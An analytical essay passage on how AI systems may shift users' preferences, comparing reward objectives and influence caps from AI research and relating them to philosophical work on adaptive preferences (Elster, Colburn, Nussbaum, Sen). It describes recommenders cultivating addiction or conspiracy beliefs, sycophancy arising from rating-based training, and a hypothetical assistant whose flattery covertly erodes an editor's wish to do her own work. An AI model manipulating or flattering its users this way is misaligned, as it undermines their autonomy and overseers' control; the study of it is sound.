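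Some influence, however, increases a recommender's reward only in the short run. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the system's recommendations. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead shows the headline, while one that optimizes further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But longer horizons could also make it worthwhile to cultivate addictive habits, which take longer to form and to increase reward.

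There may be no safe horizon between the two. In one worked example, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns a reward that shrinks with every step, while doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence scores higher overall only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, contrived example, influence scores higher at every odd horizon and at no even one.

A system's planning horizon can also be longer than it looks. A recommender might appear to plan only one step ahead because it chooses one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are good enough, it will gradually come to behave like a system that plans for the whole session.

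### Eight objectives compared

Since the choice of horizon doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI might pursue when preferences can change. The table shows the result of each objective for Bob when he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Preferences it serves | Result for Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Influenced, from a three-step horizon | Rewards making people easier to please |
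| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Influenced, even with a one-step horizon | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Left alone | Can cause lock-in, or make Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each moment without the AI | Left alone | Cannot help him improve on that course; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
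| Myopic reward | Those he has now, one step at a time | Left alone | Chooses clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still push him away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, each compared with inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

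Final reward resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people read a chatbot's answer and then rate it. Because the rating comes afterward, an answer gets a better rating if it has won them over. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and affirm its user. The resemblance is approximate, since the people who rate answers during training are often not the people who later use the system.

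Designers who collect ratings only at the end will build a system that gives no weight to past objections, even if they don't believe those objections are worthless.

### Two tests of acceptable influence

Two of the objectives contain a condition that could serve as a test of acceptable influence. Constrained real-time reward requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI, with the same probabilities. The AI may please her as much as it can within that limit. This removes any reward for changing her, but like the penalty Max Harms suggested, it rules out good changes along with bad ones. In Bob's case, the AI has only two actions and one of them changes him, so only inaction passes. If we assume the editor would otherwise have gone on wanting to choose the front page, all three versions of her example fail too. An assistant that improved her taste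 would also fail.

The other condition, unambiguous desirability, allows a policy if the person would rate its results at least as highly as those of inaction in every state of mind she could reach. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other beats in some of those states of mind without being worse in any. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and whom the AI can persuade to do either. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which is best, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

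Such agreement is probably rare. Doing nothing is always allowed, because it is never worse than itself, but any other action needs the consent of every version of the person. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, so the AI must leave him alone. Versions of a person that only a bad influence would create also get a veto. If a system could improve Bob's understanding of the news, influenced Bob might object, and his objection would count even if nobody ever turned him into a conspiracy theorist. A wiser Bob gets no veto if the AI has no way to bring him about.

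Kanwal and Tran object that this test leads to inaction and so gives little guidance. Taylor's case shows that it doesn't always lead to inaction, but the objection seems fair for most ordinary uses of AI. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is often too restrictive. They add that if no action would be unambiguously good, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

The test also handles the editor's case poorly. It gives a veto to the editor as she is at the start of the year, when she loves choosing the front page. If losing that task matters more to her than everything else the assistant does, she rejects versions A and B, which seems right, but she also rejects version C, where the change is her own decision. If the assistant's other help matters more to her, all three versions can pass, including the one with constant praise for delegation. The test compares only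 overall results, so a version with large enough benefits can pass regardless of how her mind was changed.

### Capping the amount of change

Kanwal and Tran propose to permit influence within limits. They compare the person's average preferences under the AI with her average preferences under a baseline policy, and measure the gap at each step:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline, E is an average over possible outcomes, and d is a measure of distance. The gap must never exceed δ_max, and the sum of all the gaps must stay within a budget, B. Kanwal and Tran intend these limits to restrict how far and how quickly an AI shifts someone's preferences. The cap is one of five constraints in their proposal. Another forbids the system from worsening factual errors that shape what a person wants.

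To illustrate the cap with invented numbers, suppose the editor's desire to choose the front page is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Without the assistant, her score would stay at 1. With the assistant, it falls by 0.05 a month and ends the year at 0.4. If δ_max is 0.3, she passes the limit in the seventh month, even though the change is slow. A sudden fall of 0.3 in the first month, with no change after that, would be within the limit. So δ_max restricts how far she moves from the baseline. To restrict speed as well, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

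A lasting change counts against the budget again at every step, so that sudden fall would use up 0.3 each month and 3.6 over the year. Even a small change will exhaust any fixed budget if it lasts long enough. And because the formula compares averages, it could show no gap for an assistant equally likely to strengthen or weaken her attachment by the same amount.

These flaws could be repaired, but choosing the numbers is harder. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the baseline, the distance measure and both limits. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. For the editor, the baseline might be a human assistant. If a capable human assistant would also have filled her diary and taken over the layouts, the AI in version A has barely departed from the baseline, even though she has lost just as much.

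The company that makes the assistant, the editor, or a regulator could set the cap. The company knows most about how the assistant works, but may profit when people depend on it. The editor has the best claim to decide about her own life, but the assistant may have influenced her answer by the time she considers the question, and an obedient assistant will raise the cap whenever she tells it to. A regulator could set limits for everyone, but a limit strict enough to prevent version B might also prevent version C, in which she wants a large change and has good reasons for it. A workable arrangement might let her set the limits before she starts using the assistant and require a delay before she can loosen them, though she would still have to foresee which of her preferences were at risk.

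### Small nudges that add up

Researchers had simulated a hard limit on influence before Kanwal and Tran proposed theirs. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI can leave people with fewer choices even if it serves their intentions, tells them the truth and seeks no power for itself. They define agency as having future options that contribute to well-being and being able to achieve them.

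In one model, a simulated person chooses repeatedly among four options that are equally good in the long run. How much she values each one drifts at random, and over 10,000 steps she chooses all four about equally often. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates she values most. The AI also makes her value that option slightly more, by an amount 1/200 the size of the random drift. Over time one option crowds out the others.

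Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing the same way. Random changes partly cancel out, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, they might add up to about 100 steps' worth of drift, while nudges that all favoured one option would add up to 50. The AI's original preference for that option need not reflect anything about the person. In a separate simulation, an AI only watched someone choose at random among four equally good options. It still ranked one of them best 31 percent of the time and another only 18 percent, because the rewards for some were more erratic.

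Mitelut and colleagues also tried an AI that knew only the person's initial valuations. This reduced the loss of options but did not prevent it, which fits the later finding that serving people's initial preferences does not solve the problem of influence. A hard limit on how far the AI could lower the value of an option worked better, though Mitelut and colleagues describe that result as trivial.

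The simulations support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The researchers assumed that the AI's influence raises the value of what it recommends, and the narrowing of options follows largely from that. They also measured how many options a person still considers, which is different from autonomy. The editor in version C narrows her own options on purpose, and this measure would record that as a loss.

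### The same numbers for a welcome influence

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. These ratings are the same as Bob's, and the actions and their effects on her state of mind also correspond, so the two cases are mathematically identical.

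Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the structure of the model can do both. An AI using the real-time reward objective would influence both of them, and one using unambiguous desirability would influence neither. A designer who knew which case the AI faced could choose a different objective for each, but a general assistant faces thousands of cases that nobody has sorted in advance.

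A critic could say the model leaves out too much. If it recorded that the conspiracy theories were false, or that Diana had signed up for a trainer, the two cases would no longer match. Carroll and colleagues agree that the missing facts matter, and suggest letting people rate both the AI's actions and changes from one state of mind to another. They doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts in practice. Even with those facts, somebody would have to decide which ones make a change acceptable, and calculation can't settle that question about autonomy.

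The editor example has the same problem. Versions B and C differ in how she came to change her mind, but her ratings before and after could be the same in both. The popular verdict on Diana may also be wrong. She may be on the couch because she is ill or has decided she would rather rest tonight.

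## Sour grapes: wanting less because less is available

Ratings don't show why someone's preferences changed. Jon Elster studied the causes of such changes. Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*, asks why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if the society has already shaped those wants. For a utilitarian, who counts only the satisfaction of wants, keeping the grapes from the fox in the fable does no harm, since he no longer wants them. But he thinks them sour because he was convinced he would never get them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) opens its chapter on the subject with the same argument.

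The argument also applies to an overseer who says she is content. If the newspaper editor stopped wanting to choose the front page because she no longer could, her contentment does not justify the arrangement that took that choice from her. The arrangement may still be a good one, but its defenders need another reason for it.

Elster thinks autonomy can matter more than contentment. He imagines that people in Britain before the Industrial Revolution were satisfied with little, and that industry then raised their wants faster than their incomes. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to regret the change. Elster wouldn't, because people who no longer trim their wants to their circumstances have gained autonomy, and he denies that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He assumes that wants rose in this way, without trying to prove it. He also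 cites a study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was easier. Inflated hopes might explain that result, but so might a release from sour grapes, since people may begin to want something once it comes within reach. A company that gave users back a task they had stopped wanting might therefore see satisfaction fall, and it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the change had harmed them.

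### What sour grapes is not

Several other processes make wants and options match or otherwise relieve frustration. Elster distinguishes them from sour grapes because they affect autonomy differently.

| Process | How it differs from sour grapes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Going back to the old situation doesn't by itself restore the old preference | A farm labourer moves to the city and finds out what life there is like |
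| Precommitment | The person's wants lead her to restrict her options, not the reverse | A couple marry so that neither will leave on a whim |
| Manipulation | Somebody else shapes the wants on purpose | A ruler controls what his subjects hear |
| Character planning | The person sets out to change her own desires | Someone who missed a promotion learns to enjoy the leisure of a lesser job |
| Wishful thinking | The person misjudges her situation, not the worth of the option | She decides that her superiors fear her ability |

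An experiment could help distinguish learning from adaptation. If the labourer has merely grown used to the city, moving him back to the countryside should bring back his old preference. The test is fallible, because addiction, like learning, can be hard to reverse, and people sometimes lose preferences they learned. Still, one could clear the editor's evenings for a few months, let her practise, and see whether she wants the front page again.

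Precommitment can turn into sour grapes. The couple married because they wanted to stay together, but years later they may want to stay together only because leaving has become difficult. Version C carries this risk. In five years, the editor's reasons may no longer hold, and she may stay away only because she never sees a draft.

Elster argues that although rulers benefit when their subjects want little, this benefit doesn't explain why the subjects want little. They adapt because constant frustration is hard to live with. Similarly, the company that makes the assistant may profit when users lose interest in doing things themselves, but that profit isn't evidence that the company set out to make them lose interest.

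Character planning is the process most similar to sour grapes, since both relieve the strain of wanting what one can't have. In character planning, a person notices and understands her frustration and acts on a desire about her own desires, whereas in sour grapes something more like a drive changes the desire "behind my back". Elster mentions two signs that may help to distinguish them. Sour grapes tends to make a person think less of the option she has lost, and to go further than necessary, while character planning tends to make her think more of the options she still has. In general, though, he thinks one has to look at how the desire formed.

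### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster says he can't define an autonomous want, but he offers a condition that rules out one defect. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity can't have shaped her want, though other "disreputable psychic mechanisms" may have.

Elster counts a want as autonomous even when the person had no alternative, if she deliberately schooled herself to want what she has, as the Stoics advised. The lack of an alternative is therefore only grounds for suspecting that a want isn't autonomous. He adds that sour grapes is less likely in someone who wants many things she can't have, because she evidently doesn't make a habit of giving up wants she can't satisfy.

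The condition also depends on what "free" means, and Elster leaves aside the difference between formal permission and real ability. In version A, the editor has permission to choose the page but neither the time nor the skill. If permission is enough, she meets the condition, even though it was designed to catch cases like hers. It is better to say that freedom requires ability, although this makes freedom a matter of degree. She then doesn't meet the condition, and the suspicion seems right.

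A want that formed under constraint could also outlast the constraint. Suppose the meetings stop and the editor's skill returns, but by then she has forgotten that she ever cared about the page. She knows she is now free to choose either way, but she lost interest during the year when she had no choice. Elster expects adaptive preferences to reverse when the option returns, so he might say that this one is no longer adaptive. That answer is less reassuring because it would clear a preference merely for having lasted. His essay ends by arguing that ethics must take history into account, and he cites Aristotle's view that blame can depend on whether someone had a choice earlier.

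In versions B and C the editor has permission, time and skill, so the condition rules out adaptation in both. It doesn't distinguish the influence of the assistant's praise from that of her own deliberation. Elster condemns deliberate manipulation on separate grounds, but the assistant in version B may not have been trying to change what she wants.

He tentatively adds a second condition, which compares a person's rankings before and after her options change. If she strictly prefers x to y with the first set of options, she shouldn't strictly prefer y to x with the second. Losing an option may reasonably make her indifferent between two things, or give her a preference between things she never used to compare. In his example of a violation, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard there, but once inside, he would rather be a guard than anything else,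 even a free civilian.

By this condition, the editor in version A has reversed her preference only if she now prefers not to choose the page, not if she has merely stopped minding who chooses it. But a reversal can have a good cause, since someone who loses one option may discover merits in another that she had never tried. The condition also doesn't apply to versions B and C, where her preference changed while her options stayed the same.

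### Colburn's test: could the influence work in the open?

Mongin (1991) places Elster's discussion of autonomous preferences within a broad theory of rationality, which requires rational beliefs and desires as well as consistent choices. That leaves it unclear whether the fox lacks autonomy or only rationality. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation damages autonomy but finds no adequate explanation of why. In his book, Elster treats autonomy as what remains after removing the desires produced by suspect processes, but one can't identify those processes without already knowing what autonomy is.

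Colburn also finds that Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning in several ways that don't coincide. Calling sour grapes "causal" doesn't separate the two, because character planning has causes too. Objecting that sour grapes is unconscious would also count against hunger and the desire for sleep, which nobody has to cultivate. And a desire about one's desires can't guarantee autonomy, because it may itself have adapted to circumstances.

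He starts instead by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Covert influence is one thing that prevents people from deciding for themselves. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only while she is unaware that it does.

Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. If someone in the audience learns about the frames, she may reject the craving or find her own reasons for wanting ice cream. Either way, the frames no longer explain a sincere preference. Hunger is different, because a person can know where it comes from and still want lunch. The fox is like the cinema audience, because he couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

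Character planning passes this test because the person knows what she is doing. The methods themselves may be covert, as long as she is aware of her decision to use them. Colburn mentions someone who fails to change her desires openly and turns to an expert in covert techniques.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that the argument fails to establish anything wrong with preferences formed covertly. The objection is somewhat plausible in mild cases. A filmgoer who learns about the frames might not mind, because she enjoyed the ice cream. Colburn could answer that she has now made the preference her own, and that his complaint was about the time before she knew. Colburn admits that his argument won't persuade people who understand autonomy differently or who don't think it important.

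David Zimmerman, whose work Colburn discusses, raises another difficulty. He worries that Elster can't distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which a person with very few options deliberately rids herself of the desires that make her unhappy. This process need not be covert. Colburn's theory also requires that the person would judge her values worth pursuing if she reflected on them, but someone who has given up hope might well meet that requirement. Colburn claims only that character planning can support autonomy, not that it always does.

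The covertness test works best on version B of the editor example. Suppose someone tells her that she lost interest in the front page because an assistant spent a year praising her, several times a day, for delegating. Repetition isn't a reason to prefer anything, so she could hardly accept this explanation and carry on as before. She would have to find a reason of her own or reconsider. But suppose instead that she had weighed one of the remarks, say the one about her attention being worth more elsewhere, and agreed with it. Then she already knows why her preference changed, and it passes the test. A record of everything the assistant said would be the same in both cases.

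Version C passes. It doesn't matter that the assistant kept the drafts out of sight, since she asked it to.

Colburn's test doesn't settle version A, because the facts fit two explanations. The editor may have openly lost interest as her skill declined. A lapsed pianist may know that she stopped enjoying the piano as her playing got worse, and still not want to play. If the editor's interest faded like that, nothing covert happened, and the change passes the test even though she never decided anything. But she may instead have persuaded herself, like the fox with the grapes, that choosing front pages was never real editing, so that she wouldn't mind losing it. In that case the change fails the test. If Elster's condition is read as requiring real ability, version A fails it more reliably than it fails Colburn's.

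### Looking at the preferences themselves

Both tests require knowledge of the past, which is hard to get. In *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, Bovens (1992) proposes examining the preferences a person ends up with, which are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. As Colburn describes the proposal, the fox lowers his opinion of these grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes desirable, while someone who plans her character typically revises her reasons as well.

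An interviewer could look for this kind of mismatch without knowing anything about the past year. An editor who says the front page isn't worth her time, but still judges every rival editor by his front page, has changed her mind about one case without changing her standards. The editor in version C has worked out how she wants to spend her evenings, and her preferences are consistent with each other.

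Zimmerman objects that Bovens is wrong to look at the content of a person's preferences, and so overlooks important kinds of adaptation. One of his examples is a fox who comes to believe that all grapes of that colour are sour. This fox is perfectly consistent but just as self-deceived. The objection is serious for version B. A year of remarks about what strong leaders do could give the editor an entirely new view of her job, with reasons to support it. She might pass a test of coherence because the influence had been so thorough.

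Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, builds on Bovens but looks for a mistake in the reasoning behind such preferences. A driver with a long commute cares more about fuel economy than about an elegant interior. If the economical car becomes unavailable, that gives her no reason to decide that interiors matter more, because her commute is just as long. Eftekhari does accept that an option's unavailability can count in an overall decision. So a full diary may be a good reason for the editor to let the assistant choose the front page, but not for her to care less about choosing it herself.

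In a later book chapter, *Self-Management*, Bovens (2021) compares versions of the fable. In one, the fox loses his taste for grapes, and in another he comes to believe that they are unripe. La Fontaine's fox reframes them as fit only for low-lives. Reframing doesn't require a falsehood. A smoker who finds the shop closed and remarks that smoking is unhealthy has said something true that she always knew. Similarly, "Strong leaders know what to let go" gives the editor a flattering way to see the loss of a task she loved.

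### When letting go is sensible

People routinely adapt their wants to their limits, and they are often better off for it. Even Martha Nussbaum, one of the best-known critics of adaptive preferences, accepts that it is good to give up a childhood wish to fly. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (Sandven, 1999) rejects Elster's view that adjusting desires to what is possible fundamentally conflicts with autonomy.

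Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes two easily confused ways of giving up a desire. In what Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, a person stops wanting something because wanting it was not making her happy. Breakey reserves the term sour grapes for cases where she decides that something is not worth having because she couldn't have it. The first involves a judgement about her desire, while the second involves a judgement about the object, made without any evidence.

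Hellenistic adaptation can happen without a disciplined Stoic regimen. Breakey includes the person who burns old photographs after a love affair, and even someone whose desire weakens without much conscious thought, as long as she is aware at some level that pursuing it is getting her nowhere. Adapting spares her disappointment and the anxiety of depending on luck. It can also add to her autonomy. The Stoic Epictetus warned that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is your master. Most such changes would probably pass Colburn's test too, since "I was miserable wanting it" is still a reason after she admits it.

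Breakey thinks that many of Elster's examples involve neither of these thoughts. Instead, the person works up a distaste for something and dwells on its faults, but the underlying desire remains. That would explain why she wants the thing again as soon as she can have it.

Breakey draws on an earlier defence by Bruckner, who holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. On this view it matters whether she can autonomously keep the preference, regardless of how she acquired it. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and forbidding it would harm her. The example shows that a bad origin is not enough reason to disregard what someone wants, though being forced to play may still have harmed her.

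For an overseer, though, letting go makes sense only if she has judged her situation correctly. The fox can't lower the branch, but the editor could have her evenings back by telling the assistant to move the meetings. If she gave up the page because it seemed hopeless, she was wrong about her options. Breakey expects people to endorse accurate, informed adaptation but not adaptation based on such a mistake. Bovens similarly warns that an underpaid worker may become so good at living simply that she never asks for a raise.

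Breakey also says that adapted preferences give a person genuine reasons to consent to things on her own behalf, but not good reasons for distributing opportunities to others. If the editor is content without the front page, that supports leaving her arrangement alone, but not making it the default for every new editor who installs the assistant.

### Which parts of the fable an assistant could supply

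In the fable, the fox wants the grapes, finds them out of reach, feels frustrated, stops wanting them and tells himself they are sour. An obedient assistant could put an option out of its overseers' reach and also give them a reason to think it isn't worth having.

In Version A, the AI put the option out of the editor's reach just by following her own instructions about her calendar. This wasn't precommitment, because she never meant to restrict herself. It also doesn't fit Elster's description of manipulation, because nobody was trying to change what she wanted.

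In version B, the assistant's praise gives the editor a more attractive explanation for her loss of interest than the true one. This matches only part of the fable, because what she has lost interest in is still available to her. An assistant that filled her diary on request and then congratulated her on delegating would be more troubling than one that did only one of these, and she wouldn't have to invent her own excuse. A habit of saying agreeable things would be enough to make it do this without a plan.

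The fable may fit version A less well because it depends on the fox's frustration. Elster explains sour grapes as an escape from the tension of wanting what one can't have. An editor who sees a good front page every day, whoever chose it, may feel little of that tension. Her desire might then fade from disuse, without her talking herself out of it. Whether people come to value an option less once they lose it is a question for experiments.

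The two contributions also need different remedies. If Colburn is right, telling the editor why her interest faded is enough to end a covert influence, because the influence depends on her not knowing. In version A, she could hear and believe the full explanation and still lack the free evenings and the skill to choose a front page well. She would need time and practice, and the assistant could protect both from the start by keeping one evening a week clear of meetings.

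## Desires shaped by deprivation

Keeping one evening a week free would help the newspaper editor because she once loved choosing the front page and might find she still does. The fox, too, wanted the grapes before he decided they were sour. But some people who ask for very little have no earlier desire to recover. They have always gone without, or everyone around them has told them that such things aren't for people like them. The economist Amartya Sen made such people central to the debate about adaptive preferences. Their situation matters for AI because some overseers will never have worked without an assistant.

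### People who never had the desire

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation. They didn't think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy, because they had never known any others. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They became far more discontented, but they would not have chosen to go back.

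Two other women in the book had adapted to different degrees. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She hated the beatings but thought they were part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, and she didn't think this was wrong. In Nussbaum's view, a deprived person may have to learn both that her situation is bad and that she has a right to a better one. Vasanti already knew her situation was bad, but Jayamma and the village women had to learn both.

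Elster's definition leaves out most of these women because it requires a person to give up something she once wanted. Sen's examples include lifelong habit, but they all concern basic goods such as health and food, so they are narrower than Elster's in that respect. Nussbaum thinks this restriction matters because it leaves out harmless adjustments, such as giving up her own childhood ambition to be the best opera singer in the world.

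Suppose a trainee joins the editor's newspaper at the end of the year. The assistant has chosen every front page she has worked on, and it has never occurred to her to want to choose one herself. We can't compare her preferences before and after a loss, because she hasn't lost anything. The assistant never praised delegation to her either. If something is wrong, it must be that she is missing something worth wanting, which a test of changes in her preferences can't detect.

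### Sen's argument against measuring satisfaction

Many economists measure how well off people are by how happy they are or how far they get what they want. Sen objects, citing a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nearly half of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows tended to be worse nourished and in worse health. A government that sent doctors wherever people complained most would have treated the widowers first.

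LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen as saying that practical possibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Someone who has learned to want little can therefore score highly on happiness while hungry and ill. Sen adds that such a person's hunger would matter even if they didn't mind it. He proposes judging how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be.

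The survey doesn't show how much of the gap came from the widows' low expectations. Nussbaum notes that privileged people get used to being looked after, and may be unusually discontented when the person who looked after them is gone. A widower might rate the same health lower than a widow would because he has lost his wife's care. The overseer of an obedient assistant is more like the widower in this respect, because the overseer is also used to service. She might complain loudly during an outage and never mention a skill she lost over several years.

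Evidence on how often deprivation lowers people's aims is mixed. LibreTexts reports that Tania Burchardt analyzed a long-running study of people born in Britain in 1970 and found that, among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But David Clark, who works on development, found only limited support for the argument that people adapt their desires to deprivation.

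### A list of central capabilities

Nussbaum thinks the villagers differ from the disappointed opera singer because they lacked something people have a right to. This claim requires an account of what people have a right to, and hers is a list of central capabilities that includes bodily health, bodily integrity, emotional attachments and practical reason (roughly, the ability to reflect critically and plan one's own life). In her view, governments should secure the opportunity to have each item without forcing anyone to use it. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would count a habitual preference for having an item but disregard an equally habitual preference for going without it.

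The content of a preference matters more than its history. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) cites Nussbaum's example of videos made by SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, to show poor women what options they had. The videos' effect counts as progress because people already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good. Nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day.

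Philosophers who want to do without such a list often ask what a person would want if she were better informed. Richard Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly considers the relevant facts without the influence of authority, reward or value-laden language. He counted the desires that survive as rational. Brandt expected this process to remove a distaste for collecting garbage or for marrying someone of another race, since people learn those aversions from their culture. Nussbaum replies that people may also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and love free speech. The method would remove those attitudes too, unless somebody decided which lessons to keep.

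Nussbaum still gives people's desires some weight, and it matters to her that the village women preferred the new way of life after living both ways. But their approval isn't enough to justify the change, because Bob, the man in Carroll and colleagues' model whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist, would also object to going back. An account like Nussbaum's can treat the two cases differently because clean water serves something on her list and conspiracy theories don't.

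### Khader's appeal to basic flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader wanted to help people whose preferences perpetuate their own deprivation without treating them as incompetent. According to LibreTexts, her 2011 book defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that did not favour basic flourishing, and that the person would not have formed in conditions that did. Basic flourishing is a deliberately vague minimum that people from different cultures could agree on. The definition doesn't mention autonomy or require self-deception.

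Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes another passage from the book, in which Khader words the last condition differently. This version requires only that the person might be open to persuasion once she has examined her preference and experienced better conditions. An outsider can test this by trying to persuade her, whereas nobody can observe what she would have wanted in a different life. But the result depends partly on who does the persuading. A very persuasive AI might talk people out of good preferences as easily as bad ones, so identifying the bad ones would depend mostly on the other two conditions.

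Khader leaves autonomy out for several reasons. She holds that people with adaptive preferences often choose reasonably among the options they have, and that they neglect their own good in some areas of life while defending it in others. She also fears that treating them as non-autonomous would encourage outsiders to talk them out of their whole system of values. The reviewer objects that calling them non-autonomous could do this harm and still be accurate.

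The objection seems right, but we can accept it without treating deprived people as incompetent, since they may lack autonomy in only one part of their lives. For example, Jayamma accepted unfair pay, yet Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity.

### Reasonable choices among bad options

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most of these women never preferred deprivation at all. Baber treats a desire as a felt craving and a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, given all the relevant information. A person can stop craving something and still prefer it. On this account, Jayamma ranked her possible situations as follows:

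1. A better job, with no frustration.
2. Her current job, with no frustration.
3. Her current job, with frustration.

One woman couldn't get a better job, so she kept the one she had and didn't dwell on it. Vasanti stayed with her husband because she believed that leaving would make her homeless, which she thought worse than the beatings. She left when she learned that her family would take her back. A group of village women protested once they learned that their conditions could improve. All three cases can be explained without a change in what the women valued.

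Baber contrasts the women in Nussbaum's book with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery. One hostage begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and said years later that a person's values change in such a situation. The hostages weren't eager to escape when they could, whereas the women took better options when they appeared. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* likewise argues against applying the label "adaptive preference" to forced trade-offs, such as a mother's decision to marry a financially stable man because she can't otherwise feed her daughter.

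This is convincing for Vasanti, whose adaptation Nussbaum calls the shallowest. It is less convincing where people's moral views shift. In Nigeria, the share of women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. Baber suggests that many women who gave this answer were only reporting the local rules, and that education showed them other ways to live. Some may have been, but others may have changed their values, and the figures don't distinguish the two. Baber calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's thinking speculative, but the ranking above is also a guess about what Jayamma would choose.

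If the editor in version A recovered her free evenings and her skill and then took back the front page, Baber could say that she had preferred having it all along and was worse off without it. That would address her welfare but wouldn't show whether she had lost autonomy, which Baber values only as a means of getting what one prefers. Baber even suggests that self-deception may be better than deliberate character planning because it takes less effort.

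### Disabled people's testimony

Many disabled people say they are content with their lives as they are. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to theories that would dismiss such statements. As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* explains the objection, a theorist who thinks that physical disability means lacking a central capability can either remove it from the list of central capabilities or ignore disabled people's contentment as a coping mechanism, and Barnes expects her to do the second.

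The list may also rest on circular reasoning. It is supposed to reflect agreement among people with reliable preferences, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours what is on the list.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* replies that the term covers two faults. A preference can be a poor guide to a person's own good, as the fox's was, or to what that person is entitled to. A widow who gives her food to her children may understand her interests perfectly well, because she cares more about the children than about herself or will need their support later. A government can respect her judgement without treating her contentment with less food as a reason to allot her less. The paper adds that capability theorists would not ordinarily have to exclude disabled people's preferences. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*,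 similarly finds no support for blanket claims that disabled people misjudge their own quality of life, whether one defines adaptive preferences in terms of autonomy or well-being.

The same caution should apply to people who rely on AI. A reporter with limited use of her hands might dictate her stories to an assistant and say she works better that way. An auditor who counted every task handed to the assistant as a loss would misjudge her situation. She is a good judge of how her life is going, but her contentment doesn't settle what the assistant's maker owes her. That might include another way to do the work if she changes her mind.

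### Whether adaptation is the real problem

Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), takes no position on whether the preferences in the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. The villagers' contentment with dirty water fits this argument because it would be just as harmful if they had inherited it from their parents or picked it up from an advertisement. The opera singer's preferences, by contrast, adapted without harming her.

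Eftekhari's account of the mistake in reasoning in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* could answer Dorsey's challenge in the fox's case, since the fox altered his reasons for wanting grapes. But someone who never wanted the missing good had no earlier reasons to alter, so the challenge seems to hold for cases like the villagers' and the trainee's. Learning that a preference fits someone's circumstances is a good reason to look for a fault, but the fault has to be something other than the fit, such as harm, ignorance or a lack of options.

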